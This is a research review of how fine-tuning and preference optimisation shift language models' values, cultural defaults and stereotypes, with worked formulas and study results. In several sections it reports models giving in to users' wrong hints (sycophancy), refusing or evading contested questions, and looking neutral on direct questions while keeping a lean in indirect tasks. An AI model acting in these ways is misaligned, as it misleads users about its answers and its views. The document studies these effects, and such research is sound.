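Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. Suppose the neutral share rises from 0.30 to 0.60 during 1,000 training steps and first enters that interval at step 200. The drift magnitude is then +0.30 and the drift time is 0.2.

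The team fine-tuned each base model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. Neither was designed to teach values, but they had very different effects. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of roughly 6,000, so they could hardly have detected the change any earlier. Alpaca left the same model's neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

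The models largely picked up the stances in their training examples. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations, 62% were refusals or similar evasions rather than balanced discussions, which the team attributes to GPT-3.5's tendency to decline such questions. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's conversations can therefore unintentionally pass on that model's tendency to avoid taking sides.

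The study used only the English part of WildChat, and Alpaca and the test questions are also in English, so it does not test cross-language drift. A model that learned to be neutral about immigration in English might still take sides in Hindi. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state media gives some reason to expect this, since mostly English instruction training offset less of the state media's effect on Chinese answers than Chinese instruction training did.

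### Why ordinary preference data changed little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues applied PPO, DPO or SimPO with two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report minimal changes in the models' values. The changes were small compared with the effect of WildChat, but not negligible. In their UltraFeedback results, all three algorithms lowered the neutral share on abortion, immigration and climate change, by 0.05 to 0.24. SimPO also raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

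They argue that the change was limited because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance. They call the difference in stance the value gap, and measure it as the straight-line distance between the two answers' stance distributions. If the preferred answer is rated (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for support, neutral and oppose, and the rejected one (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), the gap is only 0.07. The largest possible gap is 1.41, when one answer entirely supports the topic and the other entirely opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets had very small gaps, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

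DPO's formula shows why a small gap teaches a model little about values. For each answer y, let g(y) be the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since DPO began:

g(y) = ln( current probability of y / starting probability of y )

The loss for one pair of answers is then

loss = −ln σ( β × [ g(preferred) − g(rejected) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Training lowers the loss by widening the difference between the two g values. Suppose both answers favour immigration but the preferred one is clearer. If training made all arguments for immigration more likely by the same factor, both g values would rise equally and the loss would stay the same. The loss falls only if training favours what distinguishes the preferred answer from the other, which in this case is clarity.

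### What happened with a wider gap

To test this explanation, the team took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer that supported the value in question and one that opposed it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the experiment and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows the results for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. The last column averages the change in the preferred stance over all 11 topics.

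| Algorithm | Preferred stance | Immigration: support | Immigration: neutral | Immigration: oppose | Preferred stance, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| PPO | Oppose | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 | +0.42 |
| DPO | Oppose | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
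| SimPO | Oppose | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

On abortion, DPO raised the model's support by 0.84 or its opposition by 0.90, depending on which answers were preferred. The model had learned neutrality from WildChat, but DPO still moved it almost completely to either side.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours and moves it only partway towards one it does not. The immigration figures fit this claim, but the averages over all topics do not, since opposition rose slightly more than support. Some labels are also doubtful. On racism, training the model to prefer opposing answers raised the "support" share by 0.18 and the "oppose" share by 0.15. An answer that treats racism as a serious problem may sometimes have counted as support for the topic.

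They attribute the differences between algorithms to the formulas. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the model did move further when they weakened this penalty. SimPO trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by a fixed margin, and has little further effect once the model does so. But DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of the other two, so each training step could change the model far more. The team followed published recommendations for each algorithm, so the experiment compares three standard recipes and can't show how much of the difference comes from the formulas.

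Whether PPO changed stances only slightly also depended on the starting point. After SFT on Alpaca, training the model to prefer answers opposing immigration raised its opposition by 0.37 with PPO and 0.26 with DPO. It is unclear which model these figures describe, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, for every topic and algorithm. One set is presumably a copying error.

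A separate study of OLMo, the 2026 LessWrong post *where do llm values come from*, found a larger role for preference optimisation with the model's ordinary data. The researchers had a language model judge how strongly OLMo's answers favoured each of two competing values, then ranked the values at every training stage. The ranking changed significantly during SFT of the standard assistant and during DPO. It changed less during SFT of the version trained to reason at length, and least during reinforcement learning.

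According to a summary from MATS, a research and mentoring programme for AI safety, most of the change during DPO came from OLMo refusing less often. This fits the fall in neutral answers with UltraFeedback. In both cases, preference optimisation may have made the models more likely to answer, without giving them new opinions.

### Which country a model picks when none is named

Post-training can also change which culture a model treats as the default example. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", and put them to eight models in 24 languages, from English and Chinese to Hausa and Basque. They told the models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, to pick the place themselves. Another model then extracted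 the countries from each answer.

Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share was 78% for GPT-4o-mini and 43% for Command R, the lowest. Among countries where the language of the question is not official, the eight models mentioned Japan most often, 13,261 times, followed by the United States with 9,518 mentions. India, China and France were far behind. Five models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini mentioned them equally often. Even in English, Japan had 2,893 mentions and the United States 2,028. Japan was less dominant on politics, history, geography and the economy.

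Models named many more countries in English, French or Russian than in Amharic or Assamese, and the number of countries correlated strongly (0.84) with the language's share of web text. In Assamese, 83% of the answers were about India.

A model's choice of country influences what users see as typical, but it is not a value position. Describing family life in Japan does not mean endorsing Japanese family values, and an Assamese speaker may well want an answer about India. The choice of Japan, however, follows neither the users' language nor the American lean expected from earlier studies.

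To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested the models only in English. The table gives averages per model over the 1,320 questions.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no usable country | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
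| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Different countries or regions named | 116 | 149 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread. If pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to country i, and the model names K countries, the usual formula is

H = −( Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ) / ln K

The entropy H is 1 when every country named gets the same number of mentions, and approaches 0 when one country gets nearly all of them. A model can name more countries and still have lower entropy. For example, if a base model names four countries 25 times each, H is 1. If the tuned model names one country 75 times and five others 5 times each, H falls to 0.54, even though it names two more countries. Most of the real models changed in roughly this way, although Gemma-2-9B's entropy rose slightly.

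Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. The claim about the United States is weaker than it looks, because the base models so often failed to give a usable answer. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26 after tuning, while mentions of the United States went from 28 to 26. On average, then, tuning increased the focus on Japan, but the focus on the United States was already present in the base models.

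In four OLMo models that have a published checkpoint after SFT, most of the change happened during SFT. The entropy of OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during SFT and was 0.64 after the later stages. In OLMo-2-32B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then rose again to 0.71. The favoured country differed between models. During SFT, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 in OLMo-2-7B, whereas mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 in Olmo-3-7B.

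The team gave the base models a different prompt, with worked examples, which could have spread their answers over more countries. To check, the team gave three of the tuned OLMo models the base models' prompt, and those models still favoured much the same countries. Nobody has yet searched the fine-tuning examples to explain why Japan is so prominent.

### Whether tuning makes answers depend more on cues

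Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to pay attention to what the user says, which might also make it more sensitive to things it should ignore. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding seven kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and common sense. One cue, a remark such as "I think the answer is C", tested for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Others included an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply in which the model had chosen an answer.

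The study compared base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It counted a flip when a model answered the plain question correctly but, once the cue was added, chose the wrong answer that the cue pointed to.

| Model | Flips, base | Flips, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
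| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts exaggerate the difference, at least for OLMo, because a model can flip only on questions it first gets right, and the base version got fewer right. Even so, OLMo flipped on 5.3% of the questions it first got right before SFT and 57.7% after. Qwen's base model, by contrast, flipped more than its tuned one. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter and write some of its pretraining text, which might explain the difference, but the study could not test this.

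The team also looked at the models' internal activity just before the answer. In the four other base models, this activity contained little information about whether the tuned version would give in to a cue, beyond what could be predicted from the question alone. The trace was clearest when the cue was an explicit suggestion from the user. Tuning therefore seems to do more than bring out a fully formed habit. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, where training models to express particular values also made them more validating and sycophantic.

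Gupta and colleagues used non-cultural questions with correct answers, and none of the cues was a language, a nationality or a moral opinion. A model that accepts a wrong hint about logic may not change its view of abortion when the user writes in Polish. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot test with reasoning, the internal signal was much weaker.

The results still make it plausible that models become more culturally sensitive after tuning. These results fit Kovač and colleagues' finding that GPT models post-trained with human feedback were among the easiest to steer towards chosen values. Some of this sensitivity is useful, because a model that ignored context couldn't follow an instruction to answer as a typical Egyptian would. To find out whether tuning also increases cross-language drift, researchers would have to test base, SFT and final checkpoints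 on the same contested questions in several languages, with paraphrases in each language as a baseline.

### Shift, narrowing and neutrality

Post-training can change a value position in three ways, which are easy to confuse when only one summary figure is reported. In the invented example below, a model answers many questions on one topic before and after tuning. The last column gives the chance that two runs of the same question produce the same stance.

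| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Same stance twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Average position shifts | 30% | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Spread narrows | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| More neutral answers | 25% | 60% | 15% | 45% |

In the second row, the model favours the opposite side, but its stance on a repeated question varies as much as before. In the third, it always supports the claim in half of the questions, always stays neutral in a fifth and always opposes it in the rest. The topic averages are unchanged, but repeating a question no longer changes the stance. In the last row, the model takes sides less often, but when it does, it still supports the claim five times out of eight.

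A shift in a model's average position can increase or reduce cultural bias, depending on the population it is compared with. Ryan and colleagues' models moved towards American opinion, which brought them closer to one public and further from others. When the value gap is wide, DPO could move a model either way, so the direction depends on the examples that developers choose.

Narrowing makes a model more predictable, which reduces one kind of blur, but it can also remove minority views that the base model sometimes expressed. The fall in entropy after SFT is evidence of narrowing in the choice of countries, though not in stances. Drift magnitude can't detect narrowing within single questions, because it averages over all 50 questions on a topic. The third row of the table would have a drift magnitude of zero for every stance.

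Neutral answers make a model look less biased on a questionnaire, whether or not its underlying lean has changed. In *Value Drifts*, these answers came mostly from refusals in the training data, and DPO with opposing answers removed most of them on several topics. Such neutrality may be only a habit of response, and if the model learned it from English examples, it may not extend to other languages.

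## Whether tuning removes the lean or hides it

A model that starts to give neutral answers during fine-tuning, as some of Bhatia and colleagues' models did, may have lost its earlier lean or may only have stopped stating it. If tuning removed the lean, it should be gone from direct questions, from indirect tasks such as choosing a side in a dilemma, from other languages, and from the internal activity that produces the answers. If tuning masked the lean, only the direct answers should change. Here is an invented model that supported some claim twice as often as it opposed it:

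| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning, lean removed | After tuning, lean masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, English | 60% support, 10% neutral, 30% oppose | 90% neutral | 90% neutral |
| Forced choice in a dilemma, English | 67% take the supporting side | 50% | 67% |
| Direct question, Hindi | 60% support, 10% neutral, 30% oppose | 90% neutral | Anything from 10% to 90% neutral |
| Internal activity | Pushes answers towards support | No push either way | Still pushes towards support |

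The top row is the same whether tuning removed the lean or hid it, so a neutral answer cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, in Waight and colleagues' account, matching answers across languages could still hide the influence of state media. The Hindi row is a weaker test than the others because neutrality learned in English may not carry over to Hindi.

The last row also needs careful reading, because a useful model has to be able to describe what Republicans or Egyptians tend to believe in case users ask. Finding that information inside a tuned model is evidence of a lean only if the information also pushes the model's own answers to one side.

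### Partisan text in Llama 3.1

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, June 2026) looks for such a hidden lean in American party politics. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta made from it through several rounds of SFT and DPO.

To locate partisanship inside the model, Tam relied on a linear probe from earlier work. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The probe learns a weight for each number, and the weights form a second list, w. The partisan score multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

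s = h · w

The earlier study had trained the probe on the Instruct model's activity for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

Tam then gave both models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model produced opinions from both sides, including that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The Instruct model answered the political prompts with a neutral description or a list of arguments. Its partisan scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.235 for the base model.

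Tam then analysed the activity at layer 18 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few recurring patterns, called features. It had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. Five matched recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero in the Instruct model for all 84 prompts.

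Finally, Tam added single features to the activity at layer 18 while the models were writing, a technique called activation steering. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when the anti-Biden feature was added and a moral imperative when the progressive feature was added. The Instruct model described them in balanced terms both times.

Tam concludes that tuning leaves partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text. Steering both models by the same amount changes the base model's writing much more than the Instruct model's, but this does not show that the structure survived from pretraining. The probe learned its direction from the Instruct model alone, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores along it have no established partisan meaning. Tam also notes that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, but this follows automatically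 from adding the same vector to both. The five silent features look more like removal than masking, at least for these prompts.

The best evidence that some of the lean remains after tuning comes from the earlier study, in which steering the Instruct model along the full partisan direction reversed some of its stances. So that direction can still affect the text the model writes.

It is doubtful that the base model had a lean to hide. It argued for whichever side the opening words suggested, much as one would expect if pretraining teaches a model a mixture of viewpoints. Tuning seems to have suppressed this side-taking, which reduces blur but gives little evidence about bias. The study also covers only one small model, in English, on one country's politics.

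### Cultural values in everyday dilemmas

The study most directly about culture is also from June 2026. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into dilemmas set in families, workplaces and the law. The question of how important religion is, for instance, became whether an employee supports replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected 600, half for testing.

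The models were tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers did not let them write an answer. They read the raw scores, z, that the model gave to the letters A and B, and converted them into a probability:

P = exp(z₁) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) )

Here z₁ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and z₂ is the score for the traditional or survival-oriented one. If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 0.73. This method excludes refusals and neutral replies, which had both been a problem with direct survey questions. Llama refused up to 30% of those questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10.

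On direct questions, all three models were near the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, where many Western countries lie. They moved further towards it in the dilemmas, where they couldn't hedge, as we would expect if tuning masks the lean. But Dang and colleagues tested no base models, so nobody knows whether tuning hid part of the lean or whether the dilemmas just produce higher scores than the survey does.

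The team also tried to move the models towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. For each training scenario they recorded the model's activity with one option attached and then with the other. The average difference between the two gave them a steering vector for each axis, which they added at four layers. A push along one axis nearly always moved the model along the other as well. They measured this with an entanglement ratio:

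E = (movement on the other axis) / (movement on the intended axis)

The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Pushing Qwen to be one unit more secular therefore also makes it about 0.8 units more self-expressive. Adding a detailed description of a typical person from the target country lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama, but only slightly for Gemma and Qwen.

The two axes are also linked among people, since countries' positions on them correlate at 0.47. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit further along one would on average be about half a unit further along the other, so the axes seem to be more strongly linked in the models than in people. The models may have learned the link from human writing and exaggerated it. The dilemmas could also have produced some of the link, because a story about defying one's parents involves both authority and personal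 choice, which belong to different axes. Either way, a developer who used this method to make a model more religious would probably also make it less accepting of homosexuality.

In Tao and colleagues' study, naming a country moved GPT-4o's survey answers across most of the map. In these much smaller models, naming a country brought choices in dilemmas significantly closer to that country's values in only one of 12 combinations of model and country. Steering together with the detailed description worked in nearly all 12.

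### Direct and indirect tests of stereotypes

Researchers have compared direct and indirect tests more often for stereotypes than for cultural values. The findings on stereotypes are only an analogy, because a stereotype about a group is not a position on a contested question.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*, a comparison that Dang and colleagues lack. In direct prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed, for example, that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In indirect prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself, and a score of 50% would mean no bias.

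| Llama 3 70B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The indirect bias grew, whereas masking alone would have left it unchanged. Sun and colleagues found a likely reason in the smaller 8B model. The internal activity for "black" and "white" in these prompts suggested race about as much as colour in the base version, but suggested colour in the tuned version. They propose that the tuned model does not connect the word pairs with race, so it does not apply whatever it learned about avoiding racism.

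Their own control weakens the case for a hidden racial bias, though. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time. When they stated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, close to the original 91.4%. Much of the original result may therefore reflect an old association between darkness and evil. Sun and colleagues reply that a pairing counts as biased if people could reasonably read it as racial. That standard is defensible for judging harm, but it is a poor way to find out what the model has stored.

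*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2, on about 45,000 prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias, from gender to caste, in seven tasks ranging from direct to indirect. In the main example, a model refuses to say whether a temple committee should be led by a Brahmin or by a Chamar, a member of a caste long treated as untouchable. But given the sentence "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" and a choice of castes, the same model picks Brahmin.

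The researchers, who work at the company Enkrypt AI, conclude that models resist stereotypes on direct tasks and reproduce them on indirect ones. Their averages only partly agree. They define a stereotype score as the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice:

| Task | Refused | Stereotype score when answered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person for a role (direct) | 16.1% | 0.98 |
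| Completing a sentence (indirect) | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The models refused more often on the direct task but stereotyped more when they answered. Even if every refusal counts as an unbiased answer, roughly 82% of the direct prompts and 74% of the indirect ones led to a stereotype. The results of a different direct task, in which models judged which of two sentences was more plausible, fit the claim better. One model scored 0.16 on that task and 0.87 on sentence completion.

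Kumar and colleagues' finding on refusals is more convincing. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused 8.7% of prompts that asked which caste fits a negative word such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive word such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models answered, they chose the expected group almost every time in both versions. Both versions express the same ranking of groups, so a model that had lost the ranking should treat them alike. The differences suggest that the models learned to avoid insults but kept the ranking. However, Kumar and colleagues tested no base models, and they infer the effect of tuning partly from Grok 4.1, which they regard as less aligned and which rarely refused.

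### Stored associations and their effects

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In Tam's results, for example, the Instruct model's scores clustered around 0.17, on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam traced about two thirds of this to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used to train the autoencoder. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, a style that happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A researcher who looked only at the scores could have reported a hidden conservative lean.

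A better test is to change the internal activity and see whether the model's preference follows. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, did this with base and tuned versions of three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They measured how much likelier a model found a stereotyped sentence, such as one about lazy Italians, than the same sentence with the opposite trait. They then added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference, and put back the original activity at one point in the network. The share of the preference that returned was

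recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If a preference of 0.20 falls to 0.05 with noise and rises to 0.17 after the repair, the recovery is 0.8.

Replacement activity from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. The associations from pretraining therefore still affected the probabilities the tuned models assigned. Tuning changed the strength of the preferences only modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the preference became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

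This largely answers the objection that the stored information is unused, at least for English stereotypes in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But the test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, and an assistant can assign a sentence high probability and still decline to write it. The results fit masking well, but Yahia and colleagues did not check whether the tuned models' direct answers had changed.

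### What an indirect task measures

When a model gives one answer to a direct question and another in a dilemma, the difference may come from the format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, both by comparing them directly and by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers then varied whether a model could answer "depends" or "equal preference".

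When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a side in every direct question and every dilemma, the rankings from the two had a correlation of about 0.2, which looks like a large gap between what the model states and what it does. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the direct questions allowed neutral answers and the ranking left those answers out. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they hardly ever took a side.

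These results count against the idea that tuning simply hides the lean. Models' unforced stated preferences predicted their choices in dilemmas fairly well. Forced dilemmas, the only kind Dang and colleagues used, can also make a model appear to have a preference when it would otherwise say that it depends. Still, a model that always breaks ties in the same direction will affect users who insist on an answer.

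A dilemma can also have an answer that nearly every model prefers, whatever its values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from different countries and developers made almost identical choices in the scenarios, with correlations close to 1. The models may share values, or the scenarios may have made one option look more sensible.

To check their indirect task, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the original survey questions and the matching dilemmas. For six of the ten topics, the survey answers significantly predicted the choices in at least one of two analyses. The link was strong for the importance of God (a correlation of 0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). It was significant but negative for trust in other people, and national pride, happiness and two other topics showed no clear link. The researchers explain that their national pride scenarios, for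 example, contrast nationalism with cosmopolitanism. A model's position on the map therefore rests partly on dilemmas that do not measure what the survey measures.

Kumar and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank sentences have a different weakness. Many people in India did traditionally consider Brahmins pure, so a completion that calls Brahmins pure may describe that belief without endorsing it.

### Steering too far

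Steering can create a preference instead of revealing one, since a strong enough push will change almost any model's text. At full strength, Tam's anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, about six times the standard deviation of the base model's scores. Dang and colleagues' interventions also affected more than values, in the worst case lowering Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61% to 53%.

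Comparing an intervention with random directions helps to show whether its effect is specific or comes from disturbing the model in general. In their study of misleading cues, Gupta and colleagues found the direction in each tuned model's activity that distinguished giving in to a cue from resisting it. Subtracting this direction corrected between 7% and 20% of the answers that the cues had spoiled, while subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. On questions without a cue, the models kept 94% to 98% of their accuracy, so the intervention did little other damage. Neither Tam nor Dang and colleagues report a control with random directions. Yahia and colleagues avoid the problem by exchanging activity between checkpoints, which adds only activity that the models produce themselves.

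Besides removing or masking a lean, tuning could create the hidden lean found in a tuned model. In the work on cues, tuning had mostly built the tendency to give in to them. In four of the five model families, the direction for that tendency in the base model barely resembled the one in the tuned model, with a similarity of 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Changes that go deeper than direct answers

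A few results suggest that tuning does more than hide a lean. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, once without a note and once with a note naming the values behind each option. If tuning only taught models to give acceptable answers when a question is openly about values, the note should change tuned models' choices more than base models'. It generally changed them less, except for Llama 3 8B. But tuned models could also be more consistent because they are more certain in general, so this is only moderate evidence that tuning does more than hide the lean.

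Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that instruction tuning can also reverse a lean, though it did so only sometimes. They placed people's survey answers in the prompt as examples, so that base and tuned models could answer political questions in the same format. Reversing a lean goes beyond hiding it, but these were direct questions, and the old lean might persist in other contexts.

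Sun and colleagues report the clearest reduction on both kinds of test. They fine-tuned the early layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms in ambiguous sentences. Indirect bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, slightly below the neutral 50%, and agreement with the direct statements fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. The model also gave fewer biased answers on a separate benchmark. The researchers think the model now recognises race in more prompts and suppresses the stereotype there. If they are right, the association is still present and the tuning hides it in more situations, even though the results look like removal. The result may be just as good for a user, as long as the suppression works on every prompt.

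Tuning seems to remove variety from a model's answers rather than hide it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of WVS respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answers. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as people's answers did. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22. Tülu 3, an assistant built from that base model, scored 0.59 after the SFT stage and 0.60 at the end of post-training. Accuracy hardly changed. The base model received a different prompt format, and some of its extra variety was probably error.

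If the missing answers were still available just below the most likely one, a higher temperature should bring them back. Ziaei tested this on a version of Tülu 3 further trained on survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its predictions and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The variety was therefore missing from the model's probabilities as well as its top answers. It could still exist deeper in the network, which Ziaei did not examine. Ziaei also did not run the temperature test on the ordinary Tülu checkpoints.

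### The missing experiment

Each of these studies lacks something that a test of cultural masking needs:

| Study | Subject | Base and tuned versions | Indirect task | Internal activity | Several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam | US partisanship | Yes | Open-ended text | Yes | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Cultural values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Racial stereotypes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
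| Kumar and colleagues | Nine kinds of stereotype | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yahia and colleagues | Stereotypes | Yes | Sentence probabilities | Yes | No |
| Ziaei | Cultural values | Yes | No | No | No |

The missing experiment would follow one model from its base version through SFT and preference optimisation, asking every checkpoint the same contested value questions in several languages. Some of the languages should have little tuning data, because a lean that tuning has only hidden in English is most likely to reappear in them. OLMo has published checkpoints and training data, but it is mainly an English model, so a multilingual model with fewer public checkpoints might be better.

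Each question would need a direct version with a neutral option, a direct version without one, and a dilemma or writing task on the same subject. Native speakers would have to answer every version so that researchers could drop any dilemma that does not measure the same thing as its question. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so every checkpoint should get the same worked examples, balanced between the two sides, as in Haller and colleagues' method. Paraphrases and repeated runs in each language would show how much of any change is noise.

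To gather internal evidence, the team would train a separate probe on each checkpoint, which Tam did not do, and swap activity between checkpoints, as Yahia and colleagues did. If the team steered the models, it would also steer them along random directions as a control.

The base model's results matter as much as the tuned model's, because tuning can only hide or remove a lean that the base model already had. If that lean disappears from every task and language after tuning, tuning removed it. If it disappears only from direct questions, tuning hid it, and if it disappears only in English, the tuning did not carry over to other languages. The answer may well differ between topics and models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far tuning shifts a model's overall profile of values, and found a shift of 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B but no more than 0.18 for two Llama 2 models. Researchers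 would therefore have to repeat the experiment on several model families before drawing a general conclusion.

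## Training toward particular cultures, a range of views or one position

A developer who managed to remove a model's bias would still have to decide how the model should answer contested value questions. It could give the same position in every language, give the position most common in the user's culture, or set out the main views fairly without taking a side. The developer must also decide whose judgments to test the answers against, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, a model could match the average views of Indians and still misrepresent the views of Indian Christians.

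### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An example of such disagreement is an imaginary country where 60% of people say abortion is justifiable and 40% say it isn't.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question and no others, and it can combine them in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. If asked about abortion, the model might explain the argument from a woman's right to control her body, the argument from the moral status of the fetus, and the views that depend on the stage of pregnancy.

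A steerable model faithfully adopts whatever perspective the context specifies. For example, it argues that abortion is wrong when a user asks for a traditional Catholic view and defends the right to choose when asked for a liberal feminist view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism, so naming a country in the prompt is a simple example.

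A distributional model has a blurred value position by design, because it matches a population's mix of views over many conversations. If 60% of the population thinks abortion is justifiable, the model would tell about 60 of every 100 users that it is and the other 40 that it is not. This is useful for simulating a survey, but each user sees only one answer and cannot tell that another user got the opposite.

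Most tests of stance would count an Overton answer as neutral, so a researcher would have to read it to find out whether it covers the main views or just avoids the question. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, produced such answers by combining a general model with several community-specific ones and using a further model to merge their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several defensible views by itself.

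### The case for and against each target

A model trained toward a single position treats users equally, because two people who describe the same problem in Hindi and in Russian get the same advice. Anyone can check the model's position by asking in one language. A government would also find it harder to change the answers in its own language by controlling the press.

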